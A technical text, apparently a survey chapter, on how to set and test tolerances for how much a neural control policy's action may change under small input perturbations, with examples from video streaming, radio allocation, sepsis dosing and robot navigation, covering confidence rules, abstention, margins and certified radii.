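Noise often has no firm maximum, so the engineer has to choose what fraction of readings may err by more than ε. Pensieve makes one decision for each segment of video, typically every four seconds, which is about 900 an hour. If one reading in a thousand errs by more than ε, the tolerance fails to cover about one decision an hour. If someone might alter the readings on purpose, ε has to be based on how far that person could move them rather than on measured noise.

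### From harm to a permitted change

The permitted change t is the largest action distance that the tolerance accepts. Zangooei and colleagues set their limit d to about half the length of each policy's action list, which gave 3 levels for Pensieve, and 8 and 16 for the versions of CMARS (the radio-allocation policy) with 15 and 30 actions. This makes the checks comparable across policies, but it does not show that the people who use the system would accept a jump of half the list.

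A tolerance can be based on the harm a jump would cause. Suppose Pensieve has five seconds of video in its buffer, the link carries 1,500 kbps and the next segment lasts four seconds. At a bitrate of b kbps, the segment takes 4b/1,500 seconds to download. If that is more than five seconds, playback stalls for the difference.

| Bitrate chosen (kbps) | Download time (s) | Stall (s) |
|---|---|---|
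| 1,200 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,850 | 4.9 | 0 |
| 2,850 | 7.6 | 2.6 |
| 4,300 | 11.5 | 6.5 |

If the policy would choose 1,850 kbps on an exact reading, a jump of one level up causes a stall of 2.6 seconds, and a jump of two levels causes a stall of 6.5 seconds. A designer who accepts stalls of up to three seconds would set t = 1 for this state. A designer who accepts none would need t = 0, which no useful policy can meet over a whole region, so the tolerance can limit the size of the harm but not eliminate it.

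The answer depends on the state. With 20 seconds in the buffer, none of the six bitrates would stall playback on the same link. The engineer can split the region by buffer level and give each part its own t. If two neighbouring inputs fall on opposite sides of the split, the stricter limit applies, because the rule uses each input in turn as the starting point.

In this example, a bitrate that is too high stops the video, while one that is too low only gives a poorer picture for four seconds, so it would make sense to allow larger falls than rises. The robustness version cannot do this because its shifts run both ways. If a shift takes one input to another, the opposite shift takes it back, and a rise in the first direction is a fall in the second. Limiting rises to one level therefore limits falls to one level as well, except at the edge of the region.

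A limit on action changes in one direction needs an input shift that also has a direction. For example, the engineer can require that when the throughput reading falls and nothing else changes, the bitrate rises by at most t levels. This is the monotonicity rule for throughput, stated for a falling reading instead of a rising one. The engineer can also measure direction from the current action, since a new dose can be called higher or lower than the last one regardless of how the readings changed.

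### Levels and physical units

A count of levels measures harm well only if the levels are evenly spaced. Pensieve's bitrates are 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kbps, so a change of two levels can be as small as 900 kbps or as large as 2,450 kbps.

| Two-level change (kbps) | Difference (kbps) | Ratio of higher to lower |
|---|---|---|
| 300 and 1,200 | 900 | 4.0 |
| 750 and 1,850 | 1,100 | 2.5 |
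| 1,200 and 2,850 | 1,650 | 2.4 |
| 1,850 and 4,300 | 2,450 | 2.3 |

The change at the top of the list is the largest in kbps but the smallest as a ratio. Download time grows with the number of kilobits, so a limit meant to prevent stalls should use the difference in kbps. For a limit meant to protect picture quality, the ratio is the better measure if viewers notice proportional changes.

The general form allows either, because f can compare the physical quantities directly. For example, a limit of 1,450 kbps accepts every one-level change and the two smaller two-level changes. It rejects the two larger two-level changes and every change of three or more levels, since the smallest of these is 1,550 kbps.

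### A limit argued from harm to patients

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) derived the limit from a list of harms. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and severe cases need intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The neural policy they studied recommends doses of both by picking one of 25 actions, which combine five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels. The actions can therefore be ordered by fluid dose or by vasopressor dose.

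Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through the treatment process and asked at each step what could go wrong. One hazard they found was a sudden change between consecutive vasopressor doses. A sharp drop can cause dangerously low blood pressure, kidney failure, a heart attack or a stroke, and a sharp rise can cause high blood pressure, an irregular heartbeat, fluid in the lungs or a stroke.

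*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by the same team, explains why vasopressors need such a limit and fluids don't. It reports that the body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, within seconds or minutes, so a change of dose acts almost at once. The body takes hours to clear half of a dose of fluids.

The limit on a change in vasopressor dose was 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Doctors usually regard doses above 0.5 as high and rarely use doses above 1.0. The five levels, numbered 0 to 4, are dose ranges with medians of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. Only a jump between levels 0 and 4 exceeds the limit, so the limit is equivalent to a tolerance of t = 3 levels.

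That equivalence barely holds because the levels are unevenly spaced. A three-level change is 0.27 from level 0 to 3 but 0.746 from level 1 to 4, which is only 0.004 below the limit. Level 4 also covers doses from 0.45 to 1.005, so the real change between levels 1 and 4 can be well above 0.75. The hazard analysis gives good reason to reject the largest jump, but much less reason to accept the next largest.

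The team then measured the largest one-step change for each of 2,160 patients. It exceeded the limit in 3 percent of patients under the doctors' actual treatment and in 35 percent under the learned policy. Retraining with a penalty on such jumps reduced the policy's figure to 8 percent. The requirement was only to come close to doctors' practice, which left room for the rare patient who may need a jump. The policy's estimated reward fell from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the doctors. These are estimates from a model fitted to past records, not results in patients.

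This limit applies to consecutive doses, whereas a tolerance applies to neighbouring inputs. When the patient is stable, successive readings differ only by noise, so a tolerance that covers this noise also limits the change between consecutive doses. A policy that flips from level 0 to level 4 under that noise will make the sudden dose change described in the hazard analysis. The guarantee is weaker when the patient's condition changes. If no feature moves by more than δ between two doses, the dose can change by at most t⌈δ/ε⌉ levels, which is five levels for t = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which presents a simulated treatment benchmark, notes that a policy which looks only at the patient's current state may change the vasopressor dose abruptly and often.

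A limit on how much the action may change from one step to the next can also imply a tolerance. De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025), in *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies*, simulated treatment with givinostat, a drug for a blood cancer in which the body makes too many blood cells. The seven possible doses run from 50 to 200 milligrams a day in steps of 25. Under the clinical protocol, the dose may change by at most one level per treatment cycle. Their policy is a table over 487 patient states, not a neural network, but the same calculation applies to a neural policy. From the same previous dose, one reading may lead to an increase and a slightly different one to a decrease, which puts the two new doses two levels, or 50 milligrams, apart. A limit of r levels between consecutive actions thus gives t = 2r for neighbouring inputs that share the same previous action.

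The same protocol requires a jump that any such limit should allow. Treatment stops for 14 days if the platelet count falls below 75 billion per litre, whatever the dose was, so a small drop in the count can take a patient from 200 milligrams a day to none. A specification has to list this change as an exception or exclude the threshold from the region it covers. Another approach is to limit the harm itself, as Yan and Shen (2025) do for sepsis with a training constraint based on physiological safety limits.

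### A change exactly at the limit

A tolerance of "three levels" can mean that a change of exactly three levels is allowed or that it is forbidden. Zangooei and colleagues use both meanings. Their formula accepts any change up to and including d, and they describe a Pensieve violation as a change of more than d levels, with d = 3. Yet their list of invalid pairs, the pairs of actions that the tolerance forbids at neighbouring inputs, includes 720p and 240p, which are three levels apart in the sequence 240p, 360p, 480p, 720p, 1080p and 1440p.

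Counting the pairs exposes the mismatch. With M actions, there are M − k pairs that lie k levels apart in a given direction. Adding these up for every distance above t gives the number of invalid pairs in one direction:

(M − t − 1)(M − t)/2.

For Pensieve, t = 3 gives 3 pairs and t = 2 gives 6. The published count is 6.

| Policy | Actions (M) | Stated d | Invalid pairs if t = d | Invalid pairs if t = d − 1 | Published count |
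|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| CMARS, smaller list | 15 | 8 | 21 | 28 | 28 |
| CMARS, larger list | 30 | 16 | 91 | 105 | 105 |

For CMARS, the counts alone don't determine the tolerance t, because the formula depends only on M − t. Adding one action and raising t by one leaves the count unchanged. The paper describes allocations from zero to M units, which would make M + 1 actions, and 16 actions with t = 8 also give a count of 28. But the networks have M outputs, and the violations the paper reports for the smaller list include a move from 9 units to 1, a distance of exactly 8, which t = 8 would permit. The checks therefore used t = 2, 7 and 15.

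A policy that passes still has the stated guarantee, because it has met a slightly stricter rule. Because of the error, however, a reported violation may be a change of exactly d levels, which the stated rule accepts. The move from 9 units to 1 is such a case, while the 30-action policy's jump from 3 units to 29 breaks both rules. To avoid the ambiguity, a specification can include, alongside the number, one pair of actions that is just acceptable and one that is just unacceptable.

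### The smallest limit that a policy can meet

The tolerance t has a minimum for any policy that must use both its lowest and highest levels. Suppose a policy with M levels chooses the lowest at one input and the highest at another, and both inputs lie in a box whose widest side is R. The walk used to rule out zero tolerance, with steps of at most ε, gets from one input to the other in at most N steps, where N is R/ε rounded up. The action may change by at most t levels per step and must change by M − 1 levels in total, so t must be at least (M − 1)/N, rounded up to a whole number.

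With 30 levels and features scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.01 gives 100 steps, so the floor on t is 29/100 rounded up, which is 1. With ε = 0.2 there are five steps, and the floor is 29/5 rounded up, which is 6. Setting t = 3 at ε = 0.2 would therefore prevent the policy from using its full range of actions. At ε = 0.01, the floor is 1 for all three action lists in the table above, so it is not the reason for the permitted changes of 2, 7 and 15.

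Knowledge of the task can raise the lower bound on t. Suppose that one traffic load needs 5 units and another needs 25, and that the two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in any feature. Five steps of ε = 0.02 join them, and the action has to change by 20 levels over those steps, so t must be at least 4. The calculation for the whole box, with 50 steps and 29 levels, gives a lower bound of 1. This calculation is worth doing for the closest pairs of situations that call for very different actions before checking the policy.

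A limit in physical units also has a minimum that does not depend on ε. If Pensieve uses 4,300 kbps at some inputs and lower bitrates at others, then somewhere on the walk between them it must switch between 4,300 kbps and 2,850 or less, a change of at least 1,450 kbps. No limit below that is attainable, however small the input change. For the sepsis doses, the widest gap is 0.516, between levels 3 and 4. To keep changes below 0.5, a hospital would have to add a dose between those two levels or retrain the policy to use either only level 4 or only the other levels.

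A particular policy may still be unable to meet a value of t above the floor. Because a constant policy meets any t, Zangooei and colleagues recommend these checks for policies that already earn a good reward. The largest value, t = M − 1, allows every possible change, so even a policy that assigned each input a fixed, random action would pass. With two actions, such as opening or shutting a valve, the only choices are t = 0, which no useful policy can meet over a connected region, and t = 1, which every policy meets.

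## Setting a tolerance when the actions have no order

Suppose a warehouse robot can drive on, turn left, turn right, brake or call for help. There is no natural distance between braking and calling for help, so a limit based on numbering the actions would be arbitrary. For example, if turning left is 0, braking is 1 and calling for help is 2, a limit of 1 allows a small change in input to switch the robot from turning left to braking. If braking and calling for help swap numbers, the same limit forbids that switch.

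Zangooei and colleagues define their tolerance only for actions that are numbers. To check it, however, they convert it into a list of invalid pairs of actions, and an engineer can write such a list for any set of actions. The hard part is deciding which pairs to forbid. An expert may know, or the engineer may be able to derive the pairs from the value of each action or from the network's logits.

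### Lists of allowed actions

An expert who knows what the robot should do in each situation can divide the operating region into parts and list the acceptable actions for each part. Let S(x) be the list that applies in the true state x. The policy acts on a reading that may differ from x by up to ε in each feature, so the rule is

π(x + s) ∈ S(x)

for every state x in the region and every such shift s. A list of forbidden actions works the same way. Zangooei and colleagues mention an example from earlier work on Pensieve, the video-streaming policy. If the buffer holds at most one segment of video and recent throughput is low, the policy must not choose 4,300 kilobits per second.

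Near the border between two parts, the policy has to satisfy both lists. Suppose the robot measures its distance to an obstacle with an error of up to 0.1 metres. Below 2 metres it must not drive on, and at 2 metres or more it must not call for help. A reading of 2.05 metres can come from a true distance of 1.95, so the policy must not drive on at any reading below 2.1. For the same reason, it must not call for help at any reading of 1.9 or more. Between 1.9 and 2.1 it can only turn or brake. If the lists allowed only braking below 2 metres and only driving on at 2 metres or more, no policy could satisfy them, because it would have to do both at a reading of 2.05. Neighbouring lists therefore need at least one action in common.

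This rule accepts any change between two allowed actions, however often it happens, so the vehicle that alternates between left and right until it hits the obstacle can satisfy it. The lists also cover only the situations the expert thought of.

### Lists of allowed changes

To rule out alternation, the engineer can list pairs of actions instead of single actions. M actions form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the robot has 10 pairs and a policy with 25 actions has 300.

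Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define a rule of this kind for image classifiers. A designer might allow a small perturbation to turn a dog into a cat but not into a truck. For an action a and a forbidden replacement b, the rule is

if a leads every other logit by at least δ at x, then π(x + s) ≠ b.

The rule can treat the two directions differently because the condition on the lead applies only at x. Let a be braking, b driving on and δ = 0.5. If braking leads by 0.6 at one input and the policy drives on at a neighbouring input, the pair violates the rule. If driving on leads by 0.6 and the policy brakes at the neighbour by a lead of 0.1, the pair satisfies the rule. The rule therefore limits switches away from a clear decision to brake, but not how readily the robot brakes. Its drawback is that it also allows a switch to driving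 on from any input where braking leads by less than 0.5.

Without such a threshold, a list of allowed changes may be impossible to satisfy, for the same reason as zero tolerance. On a connected region, a chain of allowed changes must link any two actions that the policy uses. Suppose the list forbids changing directly between left and right, and the robot faces an obstacle, so it must not drive straight ahead either. The policy then has to brake or call for help at some inputs between those where it turns left and those where it turns right. Braking is safe, but a robot that stays at those inputs never reaches its target.

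### Accepting a small loss of value

Two actions can have quite different effects and still be worth about the same. A value-loss rule accepts any action whose value is close enough to the best. Let Q(x, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state x and following the policy on exact readings afterwards. The rule is

max Q(x, a) − Q(x, π(x + s)) ≤ η,

where the maximum is over all actions a, and η is the largest acceptable loss. Suppose turning left is worth 8.0, turning right 7.9, braking 6.5, calling for help 3.0 and driving on −40. With η = 0.5, a wrong reading may make the robot turn right instead of left, but it must not make it brake.

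The limit η applies to each decision separately, so with a discount factor γ, the losses can total as much as η/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, η = 0.5 allows a total loss of 50, far more than the robot's expected return of 8.0. To limit the total to 5, the engineer must lower η to 0.05, and the change from left to right then exceeds the limit.

A rare disaster can also have little effect on an average. If a collision reduces the return by 100, a change of action that raises the probability of a collision by 0.4 percentage points lowers the expected return by only 0.4, so the rule allows it. An engineer who cannot accept that risk should also forbid the dangerous action outright.

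The rule requires the true values, but an engineer usually has only estimates. If each estimate may be wrong by up to e, the difference between two estimates may be wrong by up to 2e. To guarantee a true loss of at most 0.5 when e = 0.1, the engineer can accept only actions with an estimated loss of at most 0.3. If e exceeds 0.25, even the action with the highest estimate may lose more than 0.5. An error that raises all the estimates in a state equally cancels in the difference. But the argmax favours actions whose estimates are too high relative to the others, so errors that do not cancel are likely to affect the chosen action.

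Using the network's own Q-values makes the test partly circular. If the Q-values change with the input at a rate of at most L, only an action within 2Lε of the best can become the best at a neighbouring input. Any policy with 2Lε ≤ η therefore passes, even if its Q-values are wrong. In the valve example with c = 0.45, if the logits were Q-values, the computed loss from opening the valve at x = 0.499 would be 0.002, however much damage an open valve would do there. To assess the actual loss, the engineer needs an independent estimate, such as the average return from repeated simulator runs that start with each action. A policy-gradient policy has no Q-values, so the engineer needs such estimates from the start.

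### Requiring agreement only where the network is confident

If nobody can rate the actions, an engineer can fall back on the network's confidence. Let conf(x) be the softmax probability of the chosen action at x. Athavale and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a confident choice should never change under a small perturbation. In a slightly simplified notation, with a threshold τ, the rule is

if conf(x) > τ, then π(x + s) = π(x).

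The rule is one-sided because only one of the two inputs has to pass the threshold. It avoids the problem with zero tolerance because it allows the action to change where confidence is low, and confidence should be low near a decision boundary.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider this rule too strict. They give the example of an image that a network classifies as a dog with 95 percent confidence and, after a change to a few pixels, as a cat with 60 percent. If the system rejects every answer below 80 percent, nobody acts on the second one. Their two-sided rule therefore requires agreement only if both answers pass the threshold:

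if conf(x) > τ and conf(x + s) > τ, then π(x + s) = π(x).

The same paper gives a numerical example with one input, x, and two logits, x and 0. It becomes a policy if x is the logit for braking and 0 is the logit for turning left.

| x | Logit for braking | Logit for turning left | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | Brake | 0.750 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | Turn left | 0.599 |

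The threshold is 0.75, and the first confidence is just above it (0.7503). With ε = 1.5, the two inputs are neighbours. The pair fails the one-sided rule because the action changes from a confident brake to a left turn. It passes the two-sided rule because the confidence in the left turn is below the threshold.

No other pair of neighbours breaks the two-sided rule either. A confidence above 0.75 requires a margin above ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. The policy therefore brakes confidently only when x is above 1.10, and turns left confidently only when x is below −1.10. Those inputs are at least 2.20 apart. The one-sided rule holds only up to ε = 1.10, so in this example the two-sided rule holds for input changes twice as large.

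An engineer doesn't have to choose τ in advance. Athavale and colleagues (2024) searched for the lowest threshold at which they could prove the one-sided rule, and found 0.75 for a small network that rates loan applicants. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the corresponding limit using the margin to measure confidence. A threshold found this way describes what the network achieves, and the engineer still has to decide whether enough real inputs have confidence above it.

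### When confidence misleads

A network that drives on with 99 percent confidence at two neighbouring inputs where it should brake satisfies both rules at that pair, because the rules compare the policy's outputs only with each other. A confident answer can also change when it should not. Athavale and colleagues tested a network trained on records of criminal defendants to predict whether they would reoffend. They searched for two people with different recorded ethnicity and otherwise closely matching records who received different predictions, and found a pair where the network's confidence in one of the predictions was 0.969, although its overall accuracy was 74 percent.

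The opposite case is a network with low confidence everywhere, which passes both rules without any test of its behaviour. The 2024 paper acknowledges this but argues that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway, because its confidence does not match its accuracy. Researchers can measure that mismatch in a classifier by comparing its answers with the correct labels. A policy has no such labels, and its softmax gives the probability of sampling an action, not the probability that the action is right.

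Scaling the logits can change whether a pair passes a confidence rule without changing any action. If both logits in the table are ten times as large, the confidence is above 0.999 at x = 1.1 and is 0.982 at x = −0.4, so the pair fails the two-sided rule as well. If they are a tenth as large and x runs from −10 to 10, the confidence never exceeds 0.731, so every pair passes, including those that would fail with the original logits. A developer could therefore meet a confidence rule by shrinking the weights and constants of the last layer. For a policy that chooses by Q-values, the scale of the Q-values depends on the units of the reward, so a threshold on their softmax has no fixed meaning.

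Confidence also depends on the number of actions. If the largest logit exceeds a single other logit by 1.1, the confidence is 75 percent. If it exceeds 24 equal logits by 1.1, the confidence is only 11 percent, and reaching 75 percent takes a margin of about 4.3. The same τ therefore covers fewer decisions of a policy with many actions. Replacing confidence with the margin, as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do, removes this dependence but not the dependence on the scale of the logits.

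Before relying on either rule, an engineer should check how often the policy's confidence exceeds τ on recorded inputs. In a quick check during their 2026 evaluation, Athavale and colleagues found inputs above the required confidence for every network except ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, so the proofs for ACAS Xu may not cover any input.

A change of action can be harmful even when confidence is low. If the robot brakes with 51 percent confidence at one input and drives on with 51 percent at its neighbour, both rules accept the pair at τ = 0.75, but an ordinary argmax policy still carries out both actions. The argument for the two-sided rule holds only if something else takes over when confidence is low.

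### An extra output for "too close to call"

Instead of leaving that to a separate system, the network itself can abstain. Leino and colleagues build their test, which gives each logit i its own limit K_i on its rate of change, into the network as an extra output, written ⊥. If action j has the highest logit z_j, the extra output is

z_⊥ = max [z_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε],

where the maximum is over all the other actions i. If z_⊥ exceeds z_j, the network abstains.

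Suppose the logits are 2.0 for turning left, 1.7 for braking and 0.4 for calling for help, and every K is 1. With ε = 0.1, the extra output is 1.7 + 0.2 = 1.9, so the robot turns left. With ε = 0.2, it is 1.7 + 0.4 = 2.1, and the robot abstains.

This guarantees that any two neighbouring inputs lead to the same action unless the network abstains at one of them. *Position* (2025) describes this as a gap between the regions where the network gives different answers. Calculating the extra output with ε/2 is enough to keep those regions more than ε apart. A straight line between two neighbours with different actions crosses a decision boundary, and at least one of the neighbours lies within ε/2 of the crossing, so the network abstains at that neighbour. A policy that abstains whenever its confidence is at or below τ has the same guarantee if it meets the two-sided confidence rule.

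The guarantee depends on the values of K. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the method Leino and colleagues use to estimate them may not give a true upper limit. If K is too low, the network can act where it should abstain. The 2025 paper therefore computes guaranteed upper limits after training. If K is much too high, the network abstains more often than necessary.

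*Beyond Robustness* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to make an existing classifier abstain on some inputs without retraining it. An analysis first finds a set of inputs where small changes provably leave the answer the same, and the classifier then answers only inside that set. The paper develops the analysis for decision trees, but the method works for any classifier for which such a set can be computed.

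A policy that always abstains satisfies the rule, so a specification should also limit how often the policy may abstain on the inputs it receives in use.

### What a controller does when it abstains

A classifier can return no answer, but a moving robot that receives no command keeps moving. The specification therefore has to define a fallback, and the tolerance has to apply to the policy and the fallback together.

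If the fallback is a fixed action, the combined system still picks one action for every input, so it must still have flips if it uses more than one action on a connected region. A robot that brakes whenever it abstains no longer flips directly between left and right, but it does flip between left and braking, and between braking and right. Abstention helps only if these changes are acceptable and braking is safe wherever the policy may abstain. An aircraft on a collision course, for example, cannot stop in the air, and continuing straight ahead may be the worst option.

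If the fallback is one of the competing actions, it only moves the boundary between them. Suppose the vehicle in front of the obstacle turns left whenever it abstains. It then switches to a right turn at the right-hand edge of the band where it abstains, and noise there can make it alternate between the two turns as it did on the centre line.

Another option is to keep the previous action, a form of the hysteresis that de Priester and colleagues recommend for the obstacle task. The choice then depends on what the vehicle was already doing, so two runs can take different actions at the same reading without any flip between neighbouring readings. This fallback needs a starting action in case the policy abstains at the first decision. It also needs a time limit, because the old action may become dangerous while the policy is still abstaining.

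A person can take over only if there is enough time and abstentions are rare. A policy that makes 15 decisions a second and abstains on 1 percent of them would need a person to take over nine times a minute.

### Keeping the choice within a small group

Abstaining at every close decision is unnecessary when the leading actions are equally good. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the network certify a group of actions instead of a single one. Let F^k(x) be the set of the k actions with the highest logits at x. Requiring F^2(x) to stay the same under every small perturbation can be stricter than requiring the top action to stay the same.

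Suppose the logits are 5.0 for turning left, 3.0 for braking and 2.9 for calling for help, and that none can change by more than 0.2 within ε. The robot will certainly turn left, yet braking and calling for help can swap places, which changes the top two. Relaxed top-K robustness removes this defect by requiring only that, for some k from 1 to K,

F^k(x + s) = F^k(x)

for every allowed shift s. Here k = 1 works, so the input passes. With K = 2, the rule also accepts logits of 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, because the first two actions may swap but the third cannot catch up. It rejects 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, since any two of the three may end up on top. With K = 3, it would accept every input, because the set of all three actions never changes.

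The paper's printed definition allows a different k for each shift, but its explanation and test use the same k for every shift. An engineer who copies the rule should use the second version, which gives the controller one fixed group at each input.

A group of actions can stay the same and still contain a dangerous combination. If driving on has a logit of 3.0, braking 2.9 and every other action at most 1.0, the rule with K = 2 allows a change from braking to driving on. Leino and Fredrikson therefore also propose affinity robustness, in which the designer lists the allowed groups and the stable set F^k(x) must lie within one of them. A list with {turn left, brake} and {turn right, brake} allows a near-tie between turning left and braking, but not one between turning left and turning right.

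Grouping actions saves work when there are many of them. For example, one image dataset has 100 classes in 20 groups of five, so a designer can use those groups instead of judging 4,950 pairs. But if a controller must always act, its groups have to overlap. If no action belongs to two groups, no allowed change leads from one group to another, so the policy can use only one group on a connected region unless it abstains in between.

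In tests on three image datasets, the relaxed rules led to fewer abstentions than the original rule. Those tests did not involve controllers, which still have to pick one action from the group. A controller can keep its previous action if that action is still in the group, and otherwise take the one an expert considers safest.

### Matching the rule to the actions

The rules can be combined. A robot might have a list that forbids it to keep driving when it is near an obstacle, a value-loss limit for its other actions, and braking as the fallback for close decisions.

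| Rule | Suitable action space | Information needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Actions that an expert can judge in each situation | A list for each part of the region | Alternation between allowed actions |
| Allowed changes | Few actions, or many in overlapping groups | A decision on each pair or group | A series of allowed changes that does harm |
| Value loss | Actions whose effects one reward can measure | Action values and a limit on their error | Rare disasters and accumulated losses |
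| One-sided confidence | A short list with softmax probabilities | A threshold and evidence that confidence is meaningful | Harmful changes when both choices have low confidence |
| Two-sided confidence | The same, with a fallback for low confidence | The same, plus a safe fallback | Changes from a confident choice to an unconfident one, if the policy still acts |
| Abstention | Any list with a safe fallback | Limits on how fast each logit changes | Harmful changes into and out of the fallback |
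| Relaxed top-K | Many actions, with close alternatives | The same limits and a maximum group size | Dangerous combinations within a group |
| Affinity groups | Many actions that fall into overlapping groups | The same limits and a list of groups | A series of allowed changes that does harm |

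## Testing a policy at individual states

Once the tolerance is written down, an engineer can test a policy at individual states before attempting a proof over the whole operating region. The check that takes the least work is to log the margins at inputs recorded during normal use. The engineer then shifts those inputs slightly, counts the flips that break the tolerance, and computes certified radii last. A single flip that breaks the tolerance is a counterexample, so finding one early saves the work of trying to prove something false.

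### Margins that match the tolerance

The network computes every logit for every decision, so logging them costs almost nothing. The ordinary margin is too strict, however, if the tolerance accepts small changes. A near-tie between two neighbouring bitrates can only cause a change of one level, which may be acceptable. The engineer should therefore compare the top logit only with the logits of actions outside the permitted change. If action i has the highest logit at x, the tolerance-aware margin is

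m_t(x) = z_i(x) − max z_j(x),

where the maximum is over all actions j more than t levels from i. Dividing it by 2L, as for the ordinary margin, gives a certified radius within which the action cannot move by more than t levels.

Suppose actions 0 to 4 have logits of 1.00, 0.98, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and L is 5.

| Permitted change (t) | Highest logit outside it | Margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
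| 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Accepting a change of one level makes the radius 30 times as large. At ε = 0.01, the engineer cannot certify this state for t = 0 but can easily certify it for t = 1. If actions 1 and 4 swapped logits, the ordinary margin would still be 0.02, but the radius would stay at 0.002 for every t up to 3, because the two nearly tied actions would then be at opposite ends of the range.

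For actions without an order, the maximum is over the actions that the tolerance forbids as replacements for i. In both cases, the radius only covers changes of action between x and a nearby input. If the policy chooses action 2 at x and t is 1, it may choose action 1 at one nearby input and action 3 at another, and those two inputs may be close enough together for the change to break the tolerance.

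### Why many margins are small

A log from a policy that chooses by Q-values often contains many small margins, partly because each choice lasts so briefly, as in the Atari games. If a step lasts h seconds, the policy can usually correct a wrong action after h seconds, which limits the damage.

For example, a robot moves along a line at 1 metre per second and loses one point per second until it reaches a target 10 metres away. Moving towards the target is worth −10. Moving away for one step of h seconds adds 2h seconds to the trip, h out and h back, so it is worth −10 − 2h. The action gap is therefore 2h, which is 2 with one-second steps but only 0.13 with 15 decisions a second, although both values are still close to −10. The gap shrinks in proportion to the step length wherever the policy can undo the effect of one action, but stays large where it cannot, such as at the last point where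 a vehicle can turn away from an obstacle.

The decision boundary can be far away even when the gap is this small. Each Q-value in the example changes by 1 per metre, so L is 1 and the rule certifies a radius of 2h/2 = h, or about 7 centimetres at 15 decisions a second. But the two values rise and fall together, so the policy changes direction only at the target, 10 metres away. The engineer can avoid this underestimate by bounding how fast the difference between the two Q-values changes, instead of bounding each one separately.

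Small gaps also make the chosen action sensitive to the network's weights. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* found that one training update changed the top action of a deep Q-network in about a tenth of states. The researchers measured this on stored game experience by comparing each network with a copy one update older. Even after the score had levelled off, one update still changed the top action in about 5 percent of states. The researchers also asked over 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the action in 10 percent of states, and the median guess was 1,000.

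A training rule that widens action gaps reduced these changes substantially, which suggests that small gaps are part of the cause. They are not the whole cause, since replacing the deep network with a linear one also cut the changes sharply. Most of the changes were between actions with different effects in the game. Two copies of a policy saved one update apart may choose different actions in one state out of twenty. Tests therefore have to use the exact weights that will control the system, and have to be repeated after any further training.

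### Counting flips

For the second check, the engineer draws random shifts of up to ε in every feature of each recorded input. The flip rate is the share of recorded inputs at which at least one shift moves the action by more than t levels. Counting the share of all shifts instead would make an input with one bad shift in a thousand easy to miss. The engineer should also save each pair of recorded and shifted inputs whose actions differ by more than t levels, and can then use a simulator to see what the jump leads to.

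Even if no randomly drawn shift causes a violation, a small share of all possible shifts may still cause one. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) use a classical statistical result to put an upper bound on that share in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*. If more than 0.1 percent of all shifts caused a violation, the chance of missing every one of them in n random draws would be below 0.999ⁿ. After 4,603 draws without a violation, the engineer can therefore say with 99 percent confidence that at most 0.1 percent of the shifts around that input cause one.

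That remaining 0.1 percent can include the worst shifts. Suppose each of 25 features can reduce the lead of the top action by at most one unit within ε. If they all move as far as they can in the harmful direction, the lead falls by 25 units. Random shifts mostly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of 2.9 units, and the largest of 1,000 draws typically reaches about 9. If the action flips after a fall of 15 units, a random test will almost certainly miss it.

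A directed search does much better. The gradient of the lead with respect to the input shows which way to move each feature to reduce the lead. The fast gradient sign method moves every feature by ε in that direction in a single step, while projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. To test a tolerance, the engineer runs the search once for each forbidden action, trying to raise that action's logit above the current leader's.

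Several kinds of search are worth running, because one alone can make a policy look far safer than another would. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, tested a policy shared by four robots that can wait or move in four directions on an 8-by-8 grid. With ε = 0.20, a single gradient step reportedly cut the share of robots that reached their goals from 95.8 to 2.5 percent, while ten smaller steps, repeated from five random starts, cut it only to 72.5 percent. These figures are hard to reconcile, since the longer search would normally do at least as much damage.

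Both checks also depend on what the records contain. A log of smooth operation has few inputs from sensor faults or near-collisions, and noise can push the system into states it never otherwise visits. The engineer can add inputs from simulator runs with noisy readings, but some states will still be missing.

### Certified radii from the network's structure

A search can miss a harmful shift, so the last check is to compute certified radii. One way is to design the network so that L is known. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) does this for policies with discrete actions. Each neuron adds constants to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and forms a weighted sum, using fixed, positive weights that add up to less than 1. None of these operations can increase the largest difference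 between two sets of inputs, so L is at most 1 for the whole network, and half the margin is a certified radius. Using the tolerance-aware margin instead gives a certified radius for any t.

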